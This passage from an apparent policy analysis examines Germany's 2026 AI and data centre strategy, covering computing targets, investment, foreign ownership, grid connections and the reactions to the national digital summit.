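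This simple version is unfair to Germany, because it compares German megawatts with the world's computing power. Assume that the average chip in use in 2030 does four times as much computing per watt as in 2025. Then four times the electricity would give Germany 16 times the computing:

| World growth per year | World computing after five years | German share, if German computing grows 4-fold | German share, if it grows 16-fold | Electricity for the world's AI chips |
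|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 98 times | 4% of today's | 16% of today's | about 730 gigawatts |
| 2-fold | 32 times | 13% of today's | 50% of today's | about 240 gigawatts |
| 1.5-fold | 7.6 times | 53% of today's | about double today's | about 57 gigawatts |

The last column starts from Epoch AI's estimate that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. The result in the first row is hard to believe, because AI would need one and a half times as much electricity by 2030 as the United States uses, which is a little under 500 gigawatts on average. Growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

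The example also assumes that the total stock of chips grows as fast as chip sales, that no chips wear out, and that Germany hits its target exactly. The first assumption has been nearly true so far. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

Germany's share seems more likely to fall to between a sixth and a half of today's than to the 4% in the simple version. That would still be a clear step backwards for a government that wants to narrow the gap with the United States and China by 2030. Other countries have bigger plans. In September 2025, Fox and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by their planned AI supercomputers. France and Britain rose to the second group, while Germany stayed in the third with Brazil, Canada and Malaysia. The ranking is rough because the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's supercomputer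 performance. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put Colossus 2, a single site in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, at 946 megawatts, nearly twice the power of all the AI and high-performance computing in Germany in 2025.

The share of computing matters most for training frontier models, because a laboratory needs about as much as its rivals have. A company that uses AI without training it needs only enough for its own requests.

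### Public money and private money

The federal government is spending very little on private data centres. It told the Left Party in July that it had no programme to subsidise them from the budget or through special tax breaks. For 2026 it had up to €5 million for a joint European project to link smaller data centres, and its draft budget for 2027 contains €80 million. If a German consortium won an AI gigafactory, the government would also buy computing time there, spending at least €200 million in the opening phase for a large site.

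American companies are spending far more. According to planning figures that Fortune reported in October 2026, Amazon intends to invest about $220 billion this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or about €660 billion, a rate at which the four companies would spend Germany's €80 million in a little over an hour.

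That comparison is fun but not very fair, because one figure is a subsidy and the other is companies' own investment. The private pledges from October are a better match:

| | Amount | Per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October pledges, if they run for five years | €225 billion | €45 billion | Investment in Germany, not only in AI |
| October pledges, if they run for ten years | €225 billion | €22.5 billion | The same |
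| Four US companies in 2026 | €660 billion | €660 billion | Investment worldwide, mostly data centres and chips, but also warehouses and offices |

The pledges come to between 3 and 7% of what the four companies are spending this year. The American economy is about six times as large as Germany's, so a proportionate German figure would be about €110 billion a year, and the pledges reach only a fifth to two-fifths of that. The two sums also can't be treated as separate German and American money, because whatever Amazon builds in Germany counts in both.

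The government can reach its own target with far less than €660 billion. The missing 1,500 megawatts equal ten large gigafactories of 150 megawatts each. One would cost between €4 billion, EuroHPC JU's minimum, and €8 billion, the higher estimate that Fox and colleagues cite. All ten would cost €40 billion to €80 billion, or €8 billion to €16 billion a year, which companies can raise if they expect customers. There is probably enough money to reach the target, but there isn't enough to keep up with the United States.

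Some general tax breaks will help. Companies can write off up to 30% a year of the value of equipment they buy before 2028, and from 2028 corporation tax falls by one percentage point a year, from 15% to 10%. But if an operator applies for permission for a data centre now and waits the two and a half years the government allows, it would buy most of its chips after the write-off has expired.

American spending might also slow. Epoch AI calculates in its research overview, *AI data centers*, that five large US companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow to cover the difference, but not without limit. If they cut back, Germany's share of world computing would be larger than in the example above, although their German projects might be among the first they cancel.

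### Who controls a data centre that Amazon builds

Foreign-owned data centres also count towards the target. Suppose, for simplicity, that Germans control all of today's 500 megawatts and American companies build the missing 1,500. Germany would meet its target, but the share of capacity under German control would fall from 100% to 25%.

Amazon would own the chips in its data centre and choose which kind to install, perhaps ones it designed itself. It would set prices and decide which customers come first when capacity is short. German authorities would decide whether and where it may build, how much power it may draw and what it must do to protect personal data. Amazon would also have to obey American orders, including any that conflicted with German interests.

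Fox and colleagues therefore count computing as sovereign only if the data centre is in Germany or elsewhere in the EU and a German or European company runs it. They ignore where the chips come from because they think purely European AI chips are unrealistic for years to come. The Schwarz Group's site in Brandenburg counts but an Amazon site there doesn't, even if both use Nvidia processors. The test is sensible because a foreign operator can cut customers off much faster than a chip supplier can.

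More than half of the German data centre market is colocation, in which a company rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Even a German-owned data centre may therefore contain only American-owned servers.

In an emergency, the German government would find a foreign cloud data centre much harder to take over than the German subsidiaries of Gazprom and Rosneft. It put those under trusteeship in 2022, and their gas storage sites and refineries kept running. A trustee would have the data centre's building and chips, but the software that makes the chips usable depends on the owner's central systems and staff, most of whom would be in Seattle.

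Foreign ownership has advantages. Amazon brings money that German companies may not want to risk, and a data centre near a German factory responds faster than one in Virginia. US cloud companies also offer ready-made tools that are particularly useful to start-ups and that smaller European providers find hard to copy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many AI supercomputers from anywhere, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. An American company can fill a data centre in Frankfurt, for example, while a German one trains its model in Texas.

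AI computing has few owners, which is a reason for caution. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The German government says that investors from outside Europe are welcome but that it mainly wants to strengthen German and European companies. It could show whether it is succeeding by publishing each year both the megawatts of computing in Germany and the megawatts that European companies run.

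### Electricity prices, grid connections and permits

German electricity prices, including grid fees, are in the top third internationally, and electricity is a data centre's largest running cost. But the price matters less for AI data centres because their chips are so expensive.

A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, running at 80% on average, uses about 840 million kilowatt-hours a year if cooling and other overheads add a fifth. If a kilowatt-hour costs five cents more in Germany than in Sweden, the operator pays an extra €42 million a year. By the earlier estimates, the site itself costs €2.7 billion to €5.3 billion, or €530 million to €1.1 billion a year over five years, so the more expensive electricity adds perhaps 4 to 8%. This hurts a company that competes on price for training jobs, which can run anywhere, but it is bearable for a German hospital or bank that wants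 its computing nearby.

A late grid connection is worse, because an operator that waits an extra year loses a year's income from the whole site, and its customers will have signed with someone else by then. Connections are scarcest around Frankfurt, which has more than a third of Germany's data centre capacity. Data centres compete for them with battery projects and with factories that are switching from gas to electricity. Battery developers have requested more than 100 gigawatts from the operators of the long-distance grid alone, though many of these projects will never be built.

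The government changed a regulation at the end of 2025 to stop such requests from blocking the queue, and has promised to propose a new way of allocating connections. A law from the same year lets a data centre operator accept a flexible connection. An operator that needs 100 megawatts might get 40 now, with a limit at busy times, and the other 60 when the grid operator has reinforced the line. This is probably the most useful measure in the strategy for operators who need power soon, because it doesn't require a new power line at the start. The government only has to help the industry agree on standard contracts.

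Investors complain that permits take too long and that procedures vary by place. Many of these procedures were not designed for very large sites. Much depends on the municipality, and the federal government can't order it to work faster. The strategy therefore suggests making data centres more attractive to local people and identifying suitable land in advance. Some of that land is in the Rhineland's old lignite-mining area, where the grid is strong.

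The government's electricity forecast is also probably too low for its target. Data centres and smaller IT installations used about 21 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 4% of German consumption. The government expects 31 terawatt-hours in 2030, citing a study from January 2025, fourteen months before it adopted the target. If capacity doubles and operators use it as heavily as now, consumption would exceed 42 terawatt-hours. Better cooling would reduce that somewhat, but AI chips tend to be used more heavily than ordinary servers, which would increase it. Grid planners who relied on the government's forecast would probably build too little.

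The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *German Government Adopts National Data Center Strategy* (2026), describes the national data center strategy as a non-binding policy framework. Bitkom welcomes the strategy's targets but says its measures are too often vague.

### What Ifo found

Data centres are useful only if people can put them to work. On the morning of Merz's speech, Ifo published *Deutschland schlecht auf KI-Boom vorbereitet* (2026), or "Germany ill-prepared for the AI boom", an assessment commissioned by the chamber of commerce for Munich and Upper Bavaria. Ifo mostly compared Germany with other EU countries on existing indicators and did not forecast how much growth Germany would lose. It released the main results ahead of the full study.

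| Weakness | Ifo's evidence |
|---|---|
| Small high-tech sector | Information and communication technology contributes 4.6% of value added, in the lower middle of the EU |
| Dependence on imports | In 2025 Germany imported $11 billion more in these services than it exported |
| Weak digital public services | Offices are still experimenting with pre-filled forms, which are largely standard in the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Austria |
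| Skills | About 40% of eighth-graders do not reach level 2 in computer and information skills |

The last two rows come from trend.at's *Ifo* (2026), an Austrian agency report, and Stanciuc adds the continued use of paper.

The evidence on public services and skills is the strongest. To pre-fill a form, an office needs only to look up data another office already holds, and if it can't, an AI assistant can't either. Ifo reports that companies most often drop planned AI projects because they lack expertise. Schools can't do much about this by 2030, when today's eighth-graders will be only about 18, so companies will have to train the staff they have.

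The trade figures are weaker evidence. An Ifo researcher concluded from them that no other EU country depends more on foreign information technology. But the $11 billion deficit is only about 0.2% of German economic output, and bigger countries tend to have bigger deficits in dollar terms. Many American companies also book their European sales in Ireland, which inflates Ireland's software exports and makes its customers look dependent on it. The 4.6% share is also weak evidence, because large car and machine industries reduce the share of everything else. The statistics also count many programmers at German factories as part of the car industry.

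### How many companies use AI

By number of users, Germany is doing better than Ifo's headline suggests. In 2025, 26% of German companies with at least ten employees used AI, up from 20% a year earlier, according to the Federal Statistical Office. Eurostat's figures for the same year put the EU average at 20%:

| Country | Companies using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% |
| Finland | 38% |
| Sweden | 35% |
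| Germany | 26% |
| EU average | 20% |
| Poland | 8% |

The government wants 55% of small and medium-sized companies to use AI by 2030. These make up nearly all companies, so about 25% of them must have used AI in 2025. Reaching 55% by 2030 requires an increase of six percentage points a year, the same as the increase from 2024 to 2025. As with the computing target, the government would meet this target if growth continued at its current pace.

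Like the target, these surveys count any use of AI, so they are a poor guide to how much anyone gains from it. KfW (2026), the state development bank, reports that smaller companies are held back by a shortage of specialists and skills, too little time, poor data, and doubts about whether AI is secure and reliable enough. A German frontier model might ease the doubts about security, but it wouldn't give these companies more time.

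### Use it first, or control it first?

There is a reasonable case for putting wide use of AI ahead of building domestic models. The consulting firm IW Consult estimates that AI could add €440 billion to German value added in 2034, according to a fact sheet from Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the government's technology programme. Of this, €330 billion would come from using AI to work more productively and €110 billion from Germany building its own AI industry. *Der Deutschland Case* (2026), by the internet industry association eco, says Germany's speciality is applying AI and adapting existing models, and that its advantage is its industrial data and expertise.

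IW Consult's numbers are estimates of what is possible, not forecasts, but the proportion is plausible, since most countries gained more from using electric motors than from making them.

The case against is that a country has more to lose when it uses more AI that it doesn't control. If AI added €330 billion a year to Germany's economy, losing access for a month would cost up to €27 billion. Suppliers could also charge more once they saw how much their customers depended on them. If foreign companies charged 5% of the gain, Germany would pay them €16.5 billion a year, well above the whole deficit that worries Ifo today. Low use has protected Germany from these risks so far.

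Both arguments are right, and together they lead to a fairly clear order of priorities. Adoption should come first, because without it Europe has little to protect and its suppliers have no customers. Control has to grow along with adoption, and it costs least when a company is buying its first system and can still insist on being able to change the model behind it. A domestic frontier model should come last, because it is the most expensive form of control and the one most companies need least.

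German companies seem to see it much the same way. The chambers of commerce surveyed 4,686 of them in November 2025, nearly half with fewer than ten employees. The chambers' national association, DIHK (2026), concludes that digital sovereignty requires open interfaces and standards, skills, and open-source software. All of these make switching suppliers easier, and the skills to switch also help a company make better use of what it has already bought.

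## Reactions and what followed, November to December 2026

### Business wants German AI, if it is good enough

On the day the summit opened, the digital industry association Bitkom published a survey that supported Merz's case. According to its *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), 96% of companies would prefer AI from Germany, and American AI is losing favour.

Stating a preference in a survey doesn't commit anyone to buying, though, and the strongest models that German companies use come from the United States. Suppose a firm pays €30 a month for an AI assistant for each of 200 office workers, or €72,000 a year. A German assistant that cost 20% more would add €14,400, which the firm might be willing to pay. But if it were also slightly weaker and each worker lost ten minutes a week correcting it, the firm would lose about 1,530 hours over 46 working weeks. At €50 an hour, that is roughly €77,000,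 more than five times the difference in price.

The 96% figure is therefore good news mainly for German developers with a competitive product. It also suggests that if the state bought German AI first, as an anchor customer, it would not be forcing an unwanted product on the market.

On 13 November, Bitkom warned in *Digitale Abhängigkeiten gefährden die Handlungsfähigkeit der Wirtschaft* (2026) that digital dependence endangers the economy's ability to act. Its members include the German subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell much of what German companies depend on. Bitkom therefore has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, but it does have reason to prefer remedies such as more German data centres to rules that would shut out its own members.

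A company can lose some of its ability to act without any political crisis. Suppose it pays a cloud provider €2 million a year, and moving to another would cost €1.5 million. If the provider raises its price by 15%, the company pays an extra €300,000 a year. The move would take five years to pay for itself, so most managers would reluctantly accept the increase.

On 30 November Bitkom (2026) welcomed an EU draft strategy for AI in industry and asked for concrete steps to implement it, so that Europe could combine its industrial strengths with AI. In October it had similarly told the German government to set priorities and move faster. A strategy for industrial AI is closer to the specialised models in the German plan than to the frontier model Germany hopes for.

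Bitkom's statements support Merz's worry about dependence much more clearly than his claim that only leaders can be sovereign. The same is true of the positions that eco and the chambers of commerce had taken before the summit.

### The civil society case

Menhard, writing for the media service of the Catholic news agency KNA, reports that the organisers either did not invite civil society groups or moved them to side events. Leisegang and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie also say these groups were largely absent. Menhard also writes for netzpolitik.org, where Leisegang is one of the chief editors, and the Zentrum campaigns on these questions itself, so these are not three independent accounts. The Digital Ministry had announced guests from civil society beforehand, so the complaint is mostly about who appeared on the main stage.

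Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte told Menhard that chief executives "on a state-funded stage" should not be the main people to answer who benefits from AI. Merz's speech strengthens this objection, because if AI is shifting power and resources as much as he said, someone has to decide who gets them. An insurer that needs 30% fewer hours to handle its claims could pay its shareholders more or let its staff work less. Wage bargaining, competition and tax law will largely determine who benefits, and a government can influence all of them.

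Leisegang says the environment, working life, education and consumer protection came up only marginally or not at all. He also thinks the dual strategy weakens the goals of the 2025 Berlin summit, and he doubts that Germany is spending enough to develop competitive models of its own.

Jutta Horstmann is harder for the government to dismiss as an opponent of technology because she speaks for the Open Source Business Alliance, an association of open-source companies. She told Menhard that it was right for society to take up the subject and for politicians to steer it, but complained that the summit's treatment of AI had almost no substance and offered no positive vision of how it could serve society. She wanted a debate about what Germany should and should not use AI for, and about how to protect democracy, data and the environment from its effects. In her view, simply demanding more AI only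 produces justified scepticism and fear. If she is right, the way the government promotes AI makes its own adoption targets harder to meet.

#### Faster is not always better

Menhard argues that AI at best speeds up a process, including its mistakes, and that the government confuses speed with efficiency. The argument holds for only some public offices.

Suppose a permit needs two hours of an official's time but takes 60 working days, and an AI assistant cuts the work to one hour. If the file spends those 60 days waiting for a document from another office, the applicant still waits almost as long. If it is waiting because the official has too many files, the official can handle twice as many and the backlog will shrink within months. A ministry should measure how much of the delay comes from each cause before it buys the assistant.

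In *Agilität*, netzpolitik.org columnist Bianca Kastl (2026) criticizes the summit's mood and questions the idea that expanding AI faster requires deregulation and "agile" working. Seventeen programmers popularized this style of software development in 2001, and its results since then have been very mixed. Agile teams release a small piece of software, watch people use it, and change it in the next round. The method depends on listening to users, so it does not justify the government leaving them out.

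It also suits only part of the German plan. An authority can let 50 employees try an AI assistant and drop it after a month if it doesn't work, but a data centre can't be rebuilt every month, and people need to know in advance what a law will require of them.

### What "sovereign AI" means

The summit's official theme was sovereign AI, but Menhard complains that neither Wildberger nor anyone else from the government explained the term, which could mean language models developed in Europe or open-source models from anywhere. Her complaint is slightly unfair, because Germany and France had published a joint definition in June. But that definition lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another, so it doesn't settle which meaning is intended.

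Horstmann says only open-source models and applications give users full control. Her members would profit if the government agreed. She is mostly right about software, but AI users would still not have full control, because they depend on Nvidia's chips and on whoever trains the next model.

She also points out that suppliers build AI models deep into established applications, platforms and operating systems, so customers often get a model with software they already have. A town hall with 300 employees might never decide to buy an American AI model, but its office software could add an assistant that staff start using and, after a year, don't want to give up. If a federal authority started using AI this way, it could count towards the government's target of 90% of authorities using AI, although nobody there chose a supplier.

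#### Aleph Alpha goes to Canada

Germany's partnership with Canada is called the Sovereign Technology Alliance. According to Menhard, the main development under it so far is the Canadian developer Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. She thinks this shows how little the government cares about open source, because Cohere is a private company with closed software.

The purchase doesn't look like much of a gain for German sovereignty, but it isn't a clear loss. Aleph Alpha had already given up competing on large general models, which Cohere still trains. Cohere also installs models on customers' own hardware, which protects those customers from a sudden cutoff. Calling Cohere's models "closed" is a little too simple, because it has published the parameters of several, mostly under licences that restrict commercial use.

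Germany did lose a say in what the company does next. Cohere's managers in Toronto will decide, for example, whether to keep developing a product that only German authorities use. If an American company bought Cohere, it would also get the German customers, and the German government might have little power to stop the sale.

#### A dual strategy with a history

The most serious charge from the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie is that German governments have followed essentially the same dual strategy for decades while dependence on American firms steadily grew. The Zentrum adds that Merz and Macron promised a new start in 2025 but set little in motion, and that the current government must first win back society's trust.

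Europe's experience with cloud computing supports the Zentrum's account fairly well. Germany and France promoted Gaia-X, a project for a European data infrastructure, from 2019 onwards, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google soon joined it. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that European providers' share of Europe's cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has changed little since. European providers roughly tripled their sales between 2017 and 2024, but the whole market grew about sixfold.

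The government could therefore count new German data centres, contracts and start-ups as progress every year while the country becomes more dependent. To show whether the dual strategy works this time, it would have to publish the share of its AI spending that goes to European suppliers and how many of its applications could run on another model.

The Zentrum does not say what Germany should have done in the meantime. Companies that had refused American cloud services in 2017 would often have had worse software and higher costs. The Zentrum's argument is a stronger case for consistently supporting European alternatives than for giving up American products now.

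#### Wildberger and OpenAI

Menhard also mentions research by the lobbying watchdog LobbyControl, which found personal connections between Wildberger and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She suggests that little else can explain why the summit ignored the questions of whether AI is the right solution to a problem and who benefits from it.

That is speculation. Wildberger's ministry exists partly to get digital technology adopted, which is a simpler explanation for an enthusiastic conference. A digital minister also has good reason to talk to the heads of the largest AI companies. The connections matter more for public contracts, because OpenAI wants to sell its models to German authorities. The ministry could address much of the concern by disclosing Wildberger's meetings with suppliers and keeping him out of decisions about individual contracts.

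### Team Yes and Team No

In his keynote on the second day of the summit, Wildberger put himself in "Team Yes" and invited everyone to join. Menhard writes that Wildberger counted people as worriers and placed them in "Team No" if they pointed to the risks of AI or asked whether it really does what its makers promise.

There is a decent argument behind this. If a project needs the agreement of ten people, and each has only a 10% chance of stopping it, it will survive about a third of the time. Every objection may be reasonable, but the office will still end up with paper forms. Countries also learn about a technology by using it, so one that waits until every doubt is gone will know less about the risks than neighbours that have already started.

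Any buyer should first ask whether a product does what its maker promises. The Netherlands, one of the countries Merz's government wants to catch up with in digitalisation, could have avoided much harm by asking such questions earlier. Its tax authority used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checks and wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had to repay sums that ruined them, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch state later created a public register of the algorithms its authorities use.

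Most of the people in the debate also fit neither of the two teams. Horstmann wants German authorities to use AI, but with open-source models. Bitkom is enthusiastic about the technology but worries about dependence. Even Dittmann's questions about whether people can reach an office online and keep their privacy there concern how to make digital services work.

Wildberger's public position on haste was that Germany needs both speed and trust. Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026), published on the same day as his keynote, reports that he wants to take people along and sees his mission as *Tacheles umzusetzen*, roughly turning plain talk into action. Speed and trust can go together, since an office that answers in two days instead of two months will probably become more popular. But "taking people along" assumes that someone has already chosen the direction, and the critics wanted a say in that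 choice. People are also harder to bring along once they have been told they are on the losing side.

### Growth of more than four or five percent

After the summit, Wildberger continued to argue for catching up. In an interview on 19 November, he spoke about Europe's lag, Germany's computing infrastructure and digital sovereignty, as Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026) reports.

He was most specific in a dpa interview, published on 1 December in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung under the title *Digitalminister im Interview*. He called growth rates beyond "the four or five percent" that people forecast "totally realistic" and said that many jobs could follow. But he said Germany would have to use AI on a completely different scale, because it is currently too slow. He did not say which forecast he meant.

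These would be unusually high rates for Germany, which last grew by more than 4% in 2010, during the recovery from the financial crisis. As a rough check, IW Consult's estimate of a possible €440 billion gain in 2034 is about a tenth of today's output of roughly €4.5 trillion. Spread over eight years, that adds a little over one percentage point of growth a year.

| Annual growth, 2026 to 2034 | Output in 2034, in today's prices | Gain over 1% growth |
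|---|---|---|
| 1% | €4.9 trillion | |
| 4% | €6.2 trillion | €1.3 trillion |
| 5% | €6.6 trillion | €1.8 trillion |

If Germany would otherwise grow by 1% a year, reaching Wildberger's lower figure would take about three times the gain that IW Consult considers possible, and reaching the higher one about four times. He could still be right, because AI is improving quickly and an estimate based on today's uses may leave out the most valuable ones. But both figures depend mostly on his own condition, that Germany become much quicker at using AI, and a country where companies lack skilled staff and offices can't pre-fill their forms is not an obvious candidate for the fastest growth in decades.

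#### Young people and the order of things

Wildberger also told dpa that getting young people into work was the greatest social challenge of the AI age and a "generational task". Some industries are already more reluctant to hire because machines do certain tasks better. He said this needed new ideas and "another contract", but did not say what the contract would contain. By Leisegang's account, working life had hardly come up at the summit four weeks earlier.

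The issue is also difficult for Germany's trade unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a company. They have considerable rights when an employer introduces AI. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system can call in an outside expert without first proving that it needs one. But these rights mostly protect people who already have a job. If an insurer stops taking on 20 trainees a year, it dismisses nobody and may not owe any compensation, and no works council represents the people it would have taken on.

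In a 2012 wage agreement, the metalworkers' union IG Metall won a rule that employers should normally give apprentices a permanent job when they finish their training. A similar agreement could tie the introduction of AI to a minimum number of training places. Employers would object, fairly, that they can't train people for tasks that no longer exist, so the places would have to be for different work.

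Wildberger thinks it is too early to debate an unconditional basic income. He wants Germany to use AI first, then grow, and then spend the proceeds on helping people through the changes. This order makes sense for the public finances, but people may need help before the growth comes. Someone who leaves university in 2027 and finds no job can't wait for growth in 2031, and a bad start often lowers pay for years. Training places and wage subsidies for first jobs would cost far less than a basic income and could begin before the growth does.

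#### "And" instead of "either-or"

On sovereignty, Wildberger told dpa that Germany should build secure systems, keep control of its own data and promote key European technologies without shutting itself off from the United States.

The minister's formula of using both American and European AI answers a demand that Germany shut itself off, which few of his critics make. The Zentrum doubts that European AI will get enough money and attention, and the formula leaves open how much it should get. An authority could satisfy the formula by spending €99 of every €100 on American models and €1 on a European pilot project.

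Wildberger and the Zentrum hold similar views of the past. He said that Germany should have started developing the decisive technologies 20 years ago and is now under more pressure as a result. His own party led the federal government for most of those years. He wants Germany to move faster and found many more companies, while the Zentrum wants politicians to follow through on what they announce.

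In the interview, Wildberger also warned about cyberattacks, which AI is making faster and more damaging. He gave the example of attackers manipulating networked cooling systems in supermarkets and said that companies and citizens must close known security gaps. Dependence therefore extends beyond frontier models. A shop owner who can't update a freezer's controller without its manufacturer also has a sovereignty problem, which a German AI model would not solve.

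### Decisions and announcements by early December

Interviews and drafts are easy to mistake for progress, so it helps to look at what each event committed anyone to:

| Date | What happened | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Austria's chancellery dates a draft AI agenda with a warning much like the German one | Nothing yet, because it is a discussion draft |
| 30 November | Bitkom comments on the EU's draft strategy for AI in industry | Nothing yet, because it is a draft too |
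| 30 November | The EU's AI envoy gives Europe twelve to eighteen months to catch up | Nothing |
| 3 December | Bidding closes for large AI gigafactories | EuroHPC JU can now assess the bids, and expects to choose winners in early 2027 |
| 3 December | News breaks that Vodafone and Ionos are leaving Hochtief's consortium | The remaining partners have to do without them |

The gigafactory deadline matters most for Germany because Germany is in the group for large sites. Bidding for medium sites stays open until February, but a German company that missed the deadline can't switch to it because each country is on only one list. The departure of two partners is a bad sign for the Hochtief bid, but it doesn't show that the idea of a German gigafactory has failed. Companies often leave consortia when they see the final terms, and leaving before signing is better for everyone.

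By the time of the summit, EU governments had also agreed on looser data protection rules for AI training, according to a netzpolitik.org report that Leisegang links to. The rules will become law only if the European Parliament also agrees.

German funding for the plan has to come through the federal budget. The CDU, its Bavarian sister party and the SPD won 328 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag in 2025, so they can approve AI spending without opposition votes only if all three support it. This gives the SPD more influence over the plan than its small part in the speech suggests. The SPD also runs the finance ministry, which drafts the budget, and the labour ministry, which would have to deal with many of the jobs Wildberger is worried about.

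The opposition can't easily block the funding, but it can make the government answer questions, as the Left Party did in July about data centres. A similar question about the cost and budget line of each of the 18 measures would be an easy way to get the figures that the AI Nation report leaves out.

The task force has to meet at least once a quarter, so its first meeting after the summit is due by early February 2027. It is too early to blame the state secretaries for slow monitoring, but by February they should be able to say which measures each ministry has started.
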